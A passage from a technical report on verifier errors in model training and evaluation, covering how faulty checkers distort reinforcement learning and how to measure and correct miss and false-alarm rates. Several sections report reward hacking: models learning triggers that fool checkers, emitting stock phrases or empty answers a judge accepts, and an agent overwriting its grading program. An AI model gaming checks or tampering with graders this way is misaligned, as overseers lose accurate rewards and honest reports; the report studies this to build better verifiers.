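This collapse doesn't fit the rule that training succeeds whenever J is positive. The faulty verifier never rejected a right answer, so α was zero, and J could fall to zero but not below it. The rule fails because it treats all wrong answers alike. The verifier accepted every wrong answer in one style and rejected all other wrong answers, so training could make that style more common and right answers rarer.

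To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. The outcome depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Answers with "reason step by" were worse than average, and the phrase appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem, and accuracy fell to about 2%. Answers with "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but the phrase was less common, at 5.9%, and it disappeared during training with little effect. Rewarding common phrases from better-than-average answers usually led to a plateau.

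The initial miss rate, β, did not reliably predict the damage. In one variation, the verifier accepted small errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, instead of both. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass and lowered the initial β, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

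False alarms were less damaging because models can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so α began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models then improved at arithmetic, although no team or user would want these habits in a finished model.

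Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten largely prevented the plateaus. It slowed the "python" collapse but didn't prevent it, which required using the perfect verifier on every second step.

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but models have found similar ones in real model-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which the judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase. During training, 94.26% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In Li's experiments, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, mostly because the model learned that the judge would accept an empty answer. The 4B checker in the previous section may have had a similar weakness.

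### Training on weak test suites

A wrong program that passes a weak test suite once will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. One version earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, while the other had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task.

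The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on 292 tasks that neither version had trained on, the version trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both versions had improved by roughly 2 to 3 points on these tasks. The extra reward therefore did not reflect extra ability, and a team that looked only at training reward would have overestimated its progress. The weaker original tests did not measurably harm the model, however.

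The wrong passes came mostly from a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions per task and marked a task as weak if any of them passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on weak tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on other tasks.

The model does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Wrong passes did not become more common during the 400 steps, or in another experiment that ran twice as long. In most of the persistent cases, the untrained model already produced the same wrong output. This is partly because right and wrong programs that pass in the same group earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong ones. Training clearly favors wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which was true of 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

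This experiment is the source of the earlier finding that only about half of the solutions newly rejected by MBPP's extended tests were wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests and traced the other failures to causes such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. Stroebl and colleagues counted every newly rejected solution as wrong, so their MBPP results probably overstate the share of wrong passes.

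The small difference in ability might not hold for longer training or larger models. With five runs per version, the experiment could not reliably detect gaps under about 1.5 points. On new tasks with weak original tests, the version trained on those tests finished 1.60 points behind, but this result depended heavily on a few tasks, and two other model families did not clearly reproduce it.

Weak tests can also cause training to drop tasks that the model hasn't learned to solve. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training coding agents, compares loose and strengthened test suites on the same 4,889 tasks. Its training procedure removes tasks once the model appears to have mastered them. By step 250, it had removed 40.9% of the tasks with loose tests and 29.0% with strengthened ones. Some of the extra tasks removed under loose tests were probably ones where the model passed the tests without solving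 the problem, so it could no longer learn from them.

### How the type of error explains the results

These studies seem to disagree about how much verifier errors matter, but they tested different kinds of error.

| Error | Can the model change how often it occurs? | Typical effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, with J above zero | No | Slower progress and often a lower score when training stops |
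| Right work fails because of some feature | Yes, by avoiding the feature | Delay, sometimes with odd habits |
| Wrong work passes on particular tasks | Only on those tasks | Inflated rewards, with little or moderate loss of accuracy |
| Wrong work passes because of a feature that right work can share | Yes, by adding the feature | Plateau |
| Wrong work passes because of a feature that displaces right work | Yes, by adopting the feature | Collapse, if the feature is common enough at the start |

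Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of rewards, but this did limited damage because the errors did not depend on the style of the answer. Far fewer errors at the start of training can ruin a model if one habit triggers them on every problem, as "python" did. Zhang's weak tests fall between these cases. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is unlikely to pass them for the next, so learning it would add little to the model's reward.

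Errors limited to particular tasks can still do harm. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers from a model, so the verifier rewarded mistakes that a model was inclined to make. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, and it was 9 points lower on MATH-500 when every answer in the key was wrong.

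A coding agent may also find an exploit that works on every task, such as overwriting the program that grades it, which turns every failure into a pass. In experiments by Wu that Gupta and Joshi cite, Phi-4-mini ended up doing this 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems on its first attempt. Strengthening the tests for individual tasks would not have prevented this.

Most of this evidence comes from small Qwen models, including the main experiments by Zhang and by Rad and colleagues, and Lv and colleagues' result with 40% flips. The controlled experiments above mainly used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, short problems and at most 1,410 training steps. Egashira and colleagues found the same plateaus and collapse in OLMo3-32B, and Zhang's main measurements of wrong passes held up in small DeepSeek and Llama models. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, so the tolerance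 of Qwen models may not be a general rule.

The same verifier fault can affect even closely related models differently. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. It never wrote the word "python" during training, so the reward for that word never affected what it learned.

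## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

The examples so far took the miss rate β and the false-alarm rate α as given, but a team with a real verifier has to estimate both. β is usually harder to estimate because nobody has a reason to check broken work that the verifier accepts, whereas an author tends to notice and object when it rejects correct work.

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 changes, passing 780 and failing 220. People review the 220 failed changes and find that 180 are broken and 40 are correct. This review doesn't measure how many of the passed changes are broken. With the same review results, β could be 0% if all 780 passed changes are correct, or 62.5% if 300 of them are broken.

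*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read all 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects. They would have missed every defect if they had read only the conversations that failed the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also graded the conversations and noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate did not use its grades or notes.

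### Auditing a random sample of passes

Reviewing a random sample of the passes as well solves this problem. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 780 passes and find 5 broken, or 2.5%. If the other passes are similar, about 20 of the 780 are broken (780 × 2.5% = 19.5).

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 220 | 420 |
| Found broken | 5 | 180 | 185 |
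| Estimated broken | 19.5 | 180 | 199.5 |
| Estimated correct | 760.5 | 40 | 800.5 |

The estimate of β is 19.5 / 199.5 = 9.8%, and the estimate of α is 40 / 800.5 = 5.0%. As the first section explained, β differs from the share of passes that are broken, which is 2.5% here.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the passes that look suspicious, they may find more faults to fix, but they can't use the result to estimate the error rate for all 780. They should also judge each change without seeing the verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks a model judge against human labels, reports that its labeling form showed the judge's verdict and could have biased the labelers toward it. A later section covers reviewers' own errors.

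Five broken changes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval that works for small counts, is 1.1% to 5.7% for the broken share of the passes. That corresponds to 8 to 45 missed failures and a β of about 4% to 20%. Halving the interval's width requires auditing roughly four times as many passes, so a team may have to combine several batches.

### Known-bad cases and the rule of three

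Audits take more work when faults are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 changes are broken and the verifier misses 2 of them, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 passed changes to find five broken ones. It takes less work to estimate β by running the verifier on known-bad cases, which have a planted or already confirmed fault. If 10 out of 100 such cases pass, the estimate is 10%.

If a verifier misses none of n known-bad cases, its miss rate β is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The probability of catching all n cases is (1 − β)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when β is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean result on 30 cases therefore shows only that β is below about 10%, and showing that β is below about 1% takes 300 cases with no misses.

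The same rule applies to audits, but there it bounds the share of passes that are broken instead of β. If the audit above had found no broken changes in its 200 passes, up to 1.5% of the 780 passes, or about 12 changes, could still be broken. With 180 caught faults, β could be as high as 6%. Zhang and colleagues use the rule to bound the share of defects caught. Their gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so that share is below about 13%. This assumes the defects are independent, which is doubtful because they come from one agent and can share a cause.

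Results from known-bad cases are only useful if the cases resemble the generator's real faults. Planted faults may be easier to catch, so a β measured on them alone may be too low. In the HumanEval experiment described earlier, tests that Liu and colleagues selected to detect planted faults exposed far fewer of GPT-4's hidden failures than tests selected to detect other models' mistakes.

Error rates measured with deliberate attacks, by contrast, would badly overstate β for an ordinary batch. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker, trying repeatedly, found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures how many tasks have an exploitable weakness, not how often ordinary wrong patches pass. In another study they cite, meaningless answers such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase passed 80.6% of the time on average when Llama-3-70B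 was the judge and 14.6% when it was GPT-4o. Few generators would submit such answers unprompted, but the previous section showed that training can teach a model to do so. These rates are therefore a warning about training.

Confirmed faults from past work are more realistic, but how a team collected them can bias the estimate of β. If they all come from changes that this verifier rejected, it will reject them again and β will appear to be zero. If they all come from bugs that reached users, β will appear close to 100% until someone adds tests for those bugs, when the estimate drops to zero. Faults that people found without relying on the verifier avoid both problems.

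Each answer used to measure β must also actually be wrong. Zhu and Kang built a set of supposedly wrong answers from a model's mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of them were correct. A perfect verifier would accept those correct answers, so it would appear to have a β of 16.4% on that set.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team has measured α and β, it can estimate the quality of later batches from their pass rates alone. If θ is the share of work that is right, the expected pass rate is θ(1 − α) from right work plus (1 − θ)β from wrong work, which simplifies to β + Jθ. Solving for θ gives

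θ = (observed pass rate − β) / (1 − α − β)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from the study of screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. With β = 10%, α = 5% and a pass rate of 78%, the corrected figure is 0.68 / 0.85 = 80%.

The uncorrected pass rate is too high when the share of correct work is below β / (α + β), which is two-thirds for this verifier, and too low when the share is above that. It was too low for the better of the two batches in the first section and too high for the worse one. A nearly correct pass rate does not show that individual verdicts are reliable, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the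 overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

The correction divides by J, so small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the result as J approaches zero. At J = 0, the pass rate equals β whatever the quality of the work, so it can't be used to estimate that quality. The table compares the example verifier with a much weaker one on work that is 80% right.

| | Good verifier | Weak verifier |
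|---|---|---|
| Miss rate β | 10% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate α | 5% | 45% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Observed pass rate | 78% | 53% |
| Corrected share of right work | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected share if the measured α is 3 points too high | 83% | 114% |
| Approximate 95% interval | ±5 points | ±86 points |

The intervals assume that a team has 1,000 verdicts to correct and has measured each error rate on 100 labeled cases. They use the variance formula behind Lee and colleagues' interval, without its small-sample adjustments:

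[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)²β(1 − β)/m₀ + θ²α(1 − α)/m₁] / J²

Here P is the observed pass rate, n is the number of verdicts, m₀ is the number of wrong cases used to measure β, and m₁ is the number of right cases used to measure α. The whole expression is divided by J², so the width of the interval is proportional to 1/J.

The formula also shows which labels are most useful. For the good verifier, uncertainty in α contributes about eight times as much to the uncertainty in θ as uncertainty in β does, because most of the work is right. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set, for example 10 right and 10 wrong cases, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, about three-quarters should go to right work. That division is best for estimating θ, so a team that mainly wants to know β should label a larger share of wrong work.

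With too few labels, the corrected rate can be meaningless even when the verifier is good. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measures how often models recommend items that are not in a catalog. The labeled set for its movie catalog contained only three such items, and the correction turned three of the four rates negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had many more labels for a model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The model correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It would label about 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were, so the correction gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. The study sets these negative rates to zero.

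That study computes its confidence intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a random resample of the reviewed papers and slightly different error rates. It resamples whole papers because pairs from the same paper are not independent. A software team would have the same problem if several of its changes came from the same task or project.

A team may want a yes-or-no answer instead of an interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small labeled set and uses them in a statistical test that limits how often it rejects a true hypothesis.

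### Combining verdicts with a few human labels

If reviewers can label part of the current batch, prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by J. It starts with the verifier's pass rate, adds the share of labeled items that reviewers judged right, and subtracts the share of labeled items that passed.

For example, a verifier passes 78% of 1,000 unreviewed items, and reviewers label another 100 items chosen at random. The reviewers find that 80 of the 100 are correct, but the verifier passed only 78 because it rejected 4 correct items and accepted 2 incorrect ones. Adding this 2-point difference to the 78% pass rate gives an estimate of 80%, with a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The 100 human labels alone would give an interval of about ±8 points.

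A refined version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If J is close to zero, the estimate relies mainly on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can become very unstable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and, according to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), finds PPI++ more efficient for pass-or-fail verdicts.

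Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels a two-stage design needs. A model first rates every item, and then humans rate a random subset. Because the evaluators choose the subset, they know each item's chance of selection and can weight the human ratings accordingly. The estimate is then valid even if the model's ratings are poor, though it is less precise.

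Suppose a study would need n* human ratings if it had no model. With N model ratings, the number of human ratings falls to about

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. However many model ratings the team adds, it still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

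For a pass-or-fail verifier, ρ² is J multiplied by the difference between the share of fails that are broken and the share of passes that are broken. For the good verifier above, when 80% of the work is right, ρ² is 0.85 × (81.8% − 2.6%) = 0.67. With 1,000 verdicts from that verifier, 76 human reviews would be as informative as 200 without it. For the weak verifier, ρ² is below 0.01, and the team would still need 199 reviews.

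A team would learn very little about β from these 76 reviews. They estimate the share of work that is correct, and a random sample of 76 changes would contain only one or two missed failures. To estimate β, the team has to review many more passes or use known-bad cases.

Reviewing a larger share of some groups than of others can save a little more. The audit at the start of this section reviewed every failed change but only 200 of the 780 passes, so each audited pass represented 3.9 passes. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, while a poorly chosen allocation needs 195. Compared with sampling both groups equally, the best allocation saved at most 12.9% across the cases Kim examined, and barely 2% when the two correlations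 were similar.

Kim's formula needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot makes the model look better than it is, the team will collect too few human ratings, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on these savings. If a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers, ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts that are right at least half the time, and items chosen at random.

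A verifier that passes everything is right exactly as often as the generator. Compared with that verifier, one that fails some outputs gains accuracy with each fault it catches and loses the same amount with each false alarm. If its accuracy is no higher than the generator's, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches faults, so at most half of the outputs it fails are broken. ρ² is J times the difference between the broken share of the fails and the broken share of the passes. That difference is at most 0.5 and J is at most 1, so ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when J is positive.

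The good verifier above is right 94% of the time on a generator that is right 80% of the time, so the limit does not apply and the verifier can save up to 67% of the labels. Suppose the generator improves until it is right 95% of the time, while α and β stay the same. The verifier is then right 94.75% of the time, slightly less often than the generator, and only 49% of the outputs it fails are broken. ρ² falls to 0.41, so the verifier can save at most 41% of the labels. Its J is still 0.85, but fewer of the generator's outputs are broken.

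Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many human labels the verdicts could save on two benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot comparison MT-Bench. Adding the verdicts never helped more than doubling the number of human labels would, and often helped much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B on MMLU. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of pass or fail verdicts helped somewhat, and the benefit slightly exceeded that of doubling the labels when Llama3.1-405B judged the slightly weaker Llama3-70B.

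The limit matters most for models that judge code by reading it, since this may be about as hard for them as writing it. It does not apply when checking is much easier than doing the work, as it can be when a computer runs a good test suite. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

### Estimating error rates without any ground truth

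A team with several verifiers but no labels can try Dawid–Skene estimation, a 1979 method that uses only the verifiers' pattern of agreement. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as the truth and calculates each verifier's α and β. It then uses those rates to estimate the probability that each item is right, giving more weight to verifiers that seem more reliable. It recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

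In its standard form, the method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent among items with the same true status. Suppose three verifiers each pass 10% of wrong items (β = 10%). If their errors are independent, all three will pass about 1 in 1,000 wrong items, but if they share a blind spot, they may all pass the same 100 in 1,000. The method cannot distinguish those 100 items from correct work, so it will estimate β near zero for all three.

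*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found strongly correlated errors among nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the ground truth was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

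Kohli also compared the panel's accuracy with what nine independent judges would have achieved. Dawid–Skene and another weighting method closed at most 11% of this gap on any of four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli tested the combined verdicts rather than the estimated error rates, and the task was not code review, but the result shows how badly the independence assumption can fail even for models from different companies. The section on cross-checking explains how to measure such correlations. A random audit of the unanimous passes would reveal shared errors that Dawid–Skene misses when estimating β.

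### When the generator changes

A β measured on one generator may not apply to another, because model checkers tend to miss more of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's. Zhou and colleagues found the same trend with two other checking prompts and with a much larger checker, Qwen3-235B.

Correcting a pass rate with an outdated β can make it less accurate than leaving it alone. Suppose a team measured β = 32% and α = 5% on a weak generator, then switched to a strong one that is right 80% of the time. If β is now 83% and α is unchanged, 92.6% of the new generator's answers pass. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.926 − 0.32) / 0.63 = 96%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 92.6%.

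The correction does work when the share of wrong work changes but α and β stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that PPI and similar methods can become biased in that case if their labels come from an older batch with a different share of wrong work. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method that converts a judge's scores into estimated quality gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. But its estimates were off by 14 points when the share of right answers in the labeled set (30% or 70%) differed from the test set's, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 1 point. Labels from the current batch avoid this bias for PPI and also reflect any change in α or β.

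A verifier's error rates can differ even between two generators that a team is comparing. On biology questions, Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers from two models. The judge's J was 0.094 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.382 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the 95% interval for Gemma included zero. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher, with an interval that excluded a tie. In simulations where the two values of J differed by 0.3, correcting with shared error rates gave a more biased comparison than using the uncorrected pass rates.

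Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator, with an interval, before relying on shared rates. If the interval for the difference in J between two generators excludes zero, the team should not use shared rates for them. If it includes zero, shared rates may still be unsafe, because the sample may be too small to detect a real difference.

More labels from the old setting can't show whether a verifier's error rates are the same in a new one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied error rates from an audit of 288 items to a different set of 300 to compare two experimental conditions. The corrected difference ranged from −0.146 to +0.197, so it was unclear which condition scored higher. A larger audit would have narrowed this range, but the result would still have depended on the error rates being the same in both sets.

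Repeating the audit for each new generator tests that assumption directly, but a small audit can only detect large changes. If one audit finds 5 broken changes among 200 passes and the next finds 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of passes that are broken can also change because the generator produces more or fewer faults, so the team has to review the fails as well before concluding that β has changed.

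### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that use verifiers in training. Researchers would report both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The two measurements would show whether the model has learned to produce work that the verifier wrongly accepts. They note that nobody has yet measured directly how often a model in training produces such work. Their evidence for drift comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues, whose models were not in training.

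Under the protocol, researchers should also name the verifier's version and settings, because small differences in these can greatly change the error rates. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers in rewritten form. For model-based checkers, researchers should also test deliberate attacks and report the share of replies that nobody can interpret as a pass or a fail. They should report a trusted measure of success alongside the training reward, so that readers can see whether the two diverge.

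A team that merges code could keep the same records for each combination of generator and verifier. The protocol does not include a sample size, which determines whether the two measurements can detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in β from 10% to 20%, a team needs roughly 200 wrong outputs from each stage. If a fifth of the model's outputs are wrong, reviewers would have to label about 1,000 random outputs to find 200 wrong ones, and more at the end of training if the model has improved.

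## Making a single check stricter

If a verifier's miss rate β is too high, a team can make the verifier stricter. A stricter check usually catches more faults, but it may also require things that correct work doesn't need, which raises the false-alarm rate α. A verifier that rejects everything has a β of zero but is useless.

### Requiring a test to fail before the fix

A passing test is weak evidence that a bug is gone if the test would also have passed on the original code. Suppose an agent has to fix a date-formatting function that mishandles the user's locale, and its test only checks that the function returns text. The test would pass both before and after the fix.

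A fail-to-pass check excludes tests that pass even without the fix. The new test must fail on the original code and pass once the fix is applied. As *StatePortal* (2026) explains, benchmarks combine fail-to-pass tests with pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions and show that the fix has not broken something else.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents rely on tests that would fail this check. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, copied only the test code into the original buggy program, and reran each check. Of the 2,548 passes they could compare, 46.0% did not distinguish the buggy program from the fixed one. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch without a passing check that distinguished the two.

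Telling the agent that its test also passed on the buggy code reduced submissions with such tests by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a general reminder to consider its evidence. Rerunning the tests took a median of 11 seconds per run. The feedback did not detectably change how many bugs the agent fixed, and with a second model it was no better than the reminder.

The test's failure before the fix also has to come from the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) automated the check using exit codes and found every genuine fail-to-pass case, but 7–10% of the cases it approved were not genuine. In those cases the test had crashed before the fix, for example because it imported something that only the reference fix defines. Such a test also rejects a correct fix that uses a different name, because it crashes again.

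The second half of the check guards against tests that reject correct work. *Agentless* (2024), an early system for fixing GitHub issues, wrote tests that reproduced 213 of 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests accepted the reference fix, and the other 119 rejected it. A team that is still looking for a fix has no reference fix to run the tests against, so it can confirm only the first half.

Even a test that meets both conditions may misjudge other patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written test suites on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. It counted a patch as correct if the patch passed the task's official tests, and it gave no credit for runs that produced no verdict.

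| Author of the tests | Suite fails before and passes after the reference fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected the most wrong patches but also about half of the correct ones. The last column is a harsh measure because a single misjudged patch fails the whole task, and each task has about 133 patches on average.

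One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites, for the web server Caddy, failed before the reference fix and passed after it. But unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of a list of addresses, and it required an error for an empty setting. It rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official tests may also be too strict in checking the order.

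*AuraForge* (2026), which examines tests for security fixes, traces many wrong rejections and wrong acceptances to tests written with a single fix in mind. A test that depends on the details of that fix rejects other correct fixes, while a test that checks only the reported attack accepts a fix that stops only that attack.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes copies of a working program, called mutants, each with a small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if the test outputs differ from those of the original program; otherwise, the mutant survives (*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, 2026). The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

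Suppose a shop refunds the full price of anything a customer returns within 30 days:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return price
    return 0
```

The suite has two tests, which check that `refund(50, 10)` returns 50 and `refund(50, 45)` returns 0. Together they run every line. One mutant replaces `<=` with `<`. It passes both tests, although it would deny a refund on day 30. A third test, which checks that `refund(50, 30)` returns 50, kills it. If the tool also made three cruder mutants, one that replaces `<=` with `>` and two that each replace one return value with the other, the first two tests would kill all three. Adding the third test would raise the mutation score from 75% to 100%.

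A surviving mutant shows where a test is missing. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes MuTAP, a system that gives surviving mutants to a language model and asks it for tests that kill them. The HumanEval experiment described earlier showed that even a few tests chosen this way can help a lot.

Simple mutants can be too easy to catch, because a tool that only swaps operators doesn't take into account what the suite already checks. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows a language model the existing tests and asks it for faults those tests would miss. A fault counts as verified if it passes the original tests but fails the much larger EvalPlus suite. The verified fault rate was 87.7% on HumanEval and 79.1% on MBPP, although the extended MBPP tests sometimes reject correct programs.

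Mutation testing has two drawbacks. First, some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, `days < 31` is such a mutant if `days` is always a whole number, and someone has to recognize that it is harmless. Second, the method relies on the original program being correct. If the shop's policy were really 14 days, a test that expects a refund on day 30 would kill the mutant but reject a correct program.

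### Searching for inputs that expose faults

Adding random inputs to a suite soon brings little benefit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, explain this by the overlap between tests. If one random input misses a fault, similar inputs probably miss it as well. They treat n tests with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. If each test exposes a given fault with probability p, the chance of detecting it can't rise much above

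1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

however many tests the team adds. For example, if p is 10% and ρ is 0.05, 100 tests are worth about 17 independent ones and detect the fault 83% of the time. With 1,000 tests, the figure rises only to 87%. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would almost certainly detect it.

Their method, SAGA, looks for inputs likely to reveal something new. A language model studies ten correct solutions to each problem to find the boundary cases they handle, and compares users' wrong submissions with their later corrected versions. It then writes scripts that generate inputs, and a correct solution supplies the expected outputs. On problems from AtCoder, 50 of these tests detected 93.81% of wrong solutions, whereas 100 random tests detected 82.85%, so β fell from about 17% to 6%. But the SAGA suites caught every known wrong solution for only 41.33% of the problems.

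*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30B model to find inputs on which two candidate solutions produce different outputs. The model reads the problem and both programs, tries them on various inputs, and writes a small program that generates a test input. During training, it earned a reward only if the input was legal and the two outputs differed.

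The system chooses among 64 candidate solutions by running all of them on up to 512 inputs. On each input, every candidate that produces the most common output gets one vote. The candidate with the most votes across all inputs wins. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct when Qwen3-30B wrote the candidates.

| Benchmark | Candidate picked at random | Vote on random inputs | Vote on searched inputs |
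|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The model also exposed wrong programs that a benchmark had accepted. One problem asks for the highest score from repeatedly removing two neighboring numbers from a list and adding their difference to the score. For the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one accepted program returned 159 and another returned 167. The maximum is 159, which comes from removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 (21 + 61 + 77). The program that returned 167 had paired numbers that were not neighbors.

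If a problem has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Voting will choose a wrong program if most candidates share the same fault, and it will choose a program even when all 64 candidates are wrong. A team that needs a pass-or-fail verdict can instead add the inputs to its test suite and use a trusted solution to compute the expected outputs.

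### Keeping some tests hidden

Adding tests helps less if the generator can fit its code to them, as happened in the SpecBench experiments, so a team can keep some tests hidden and run them only on the finished work. Hidden tests can catch many errors that other tests miss. In the SAGA work, Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which has its own hidden tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an audit of coding agents' patches in which 68 of 877 (7.8%) failed the projects' broader developer tests.

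A comparison can be so strict that it rejects correct patches. In the same audit, 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the reference fix in some way. In a sample of 77 differences, 22 were errors, 4 were correct alternatives, and the auditors could not classify the other 51. Rejecting every patch that differs from the reference would catch those errors, but nobody knows how many correct patches it would also reject.

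A held-out suite also loses its value if the generator can resubmit until it passes, because each verdict reveals something about the hidden tests.

### Treating missing evidence as failure

The release gate that passed because none of its checks had run, described earlier, looked for failures and found none. A harness that fails by default looks for a complete set of passes instead:

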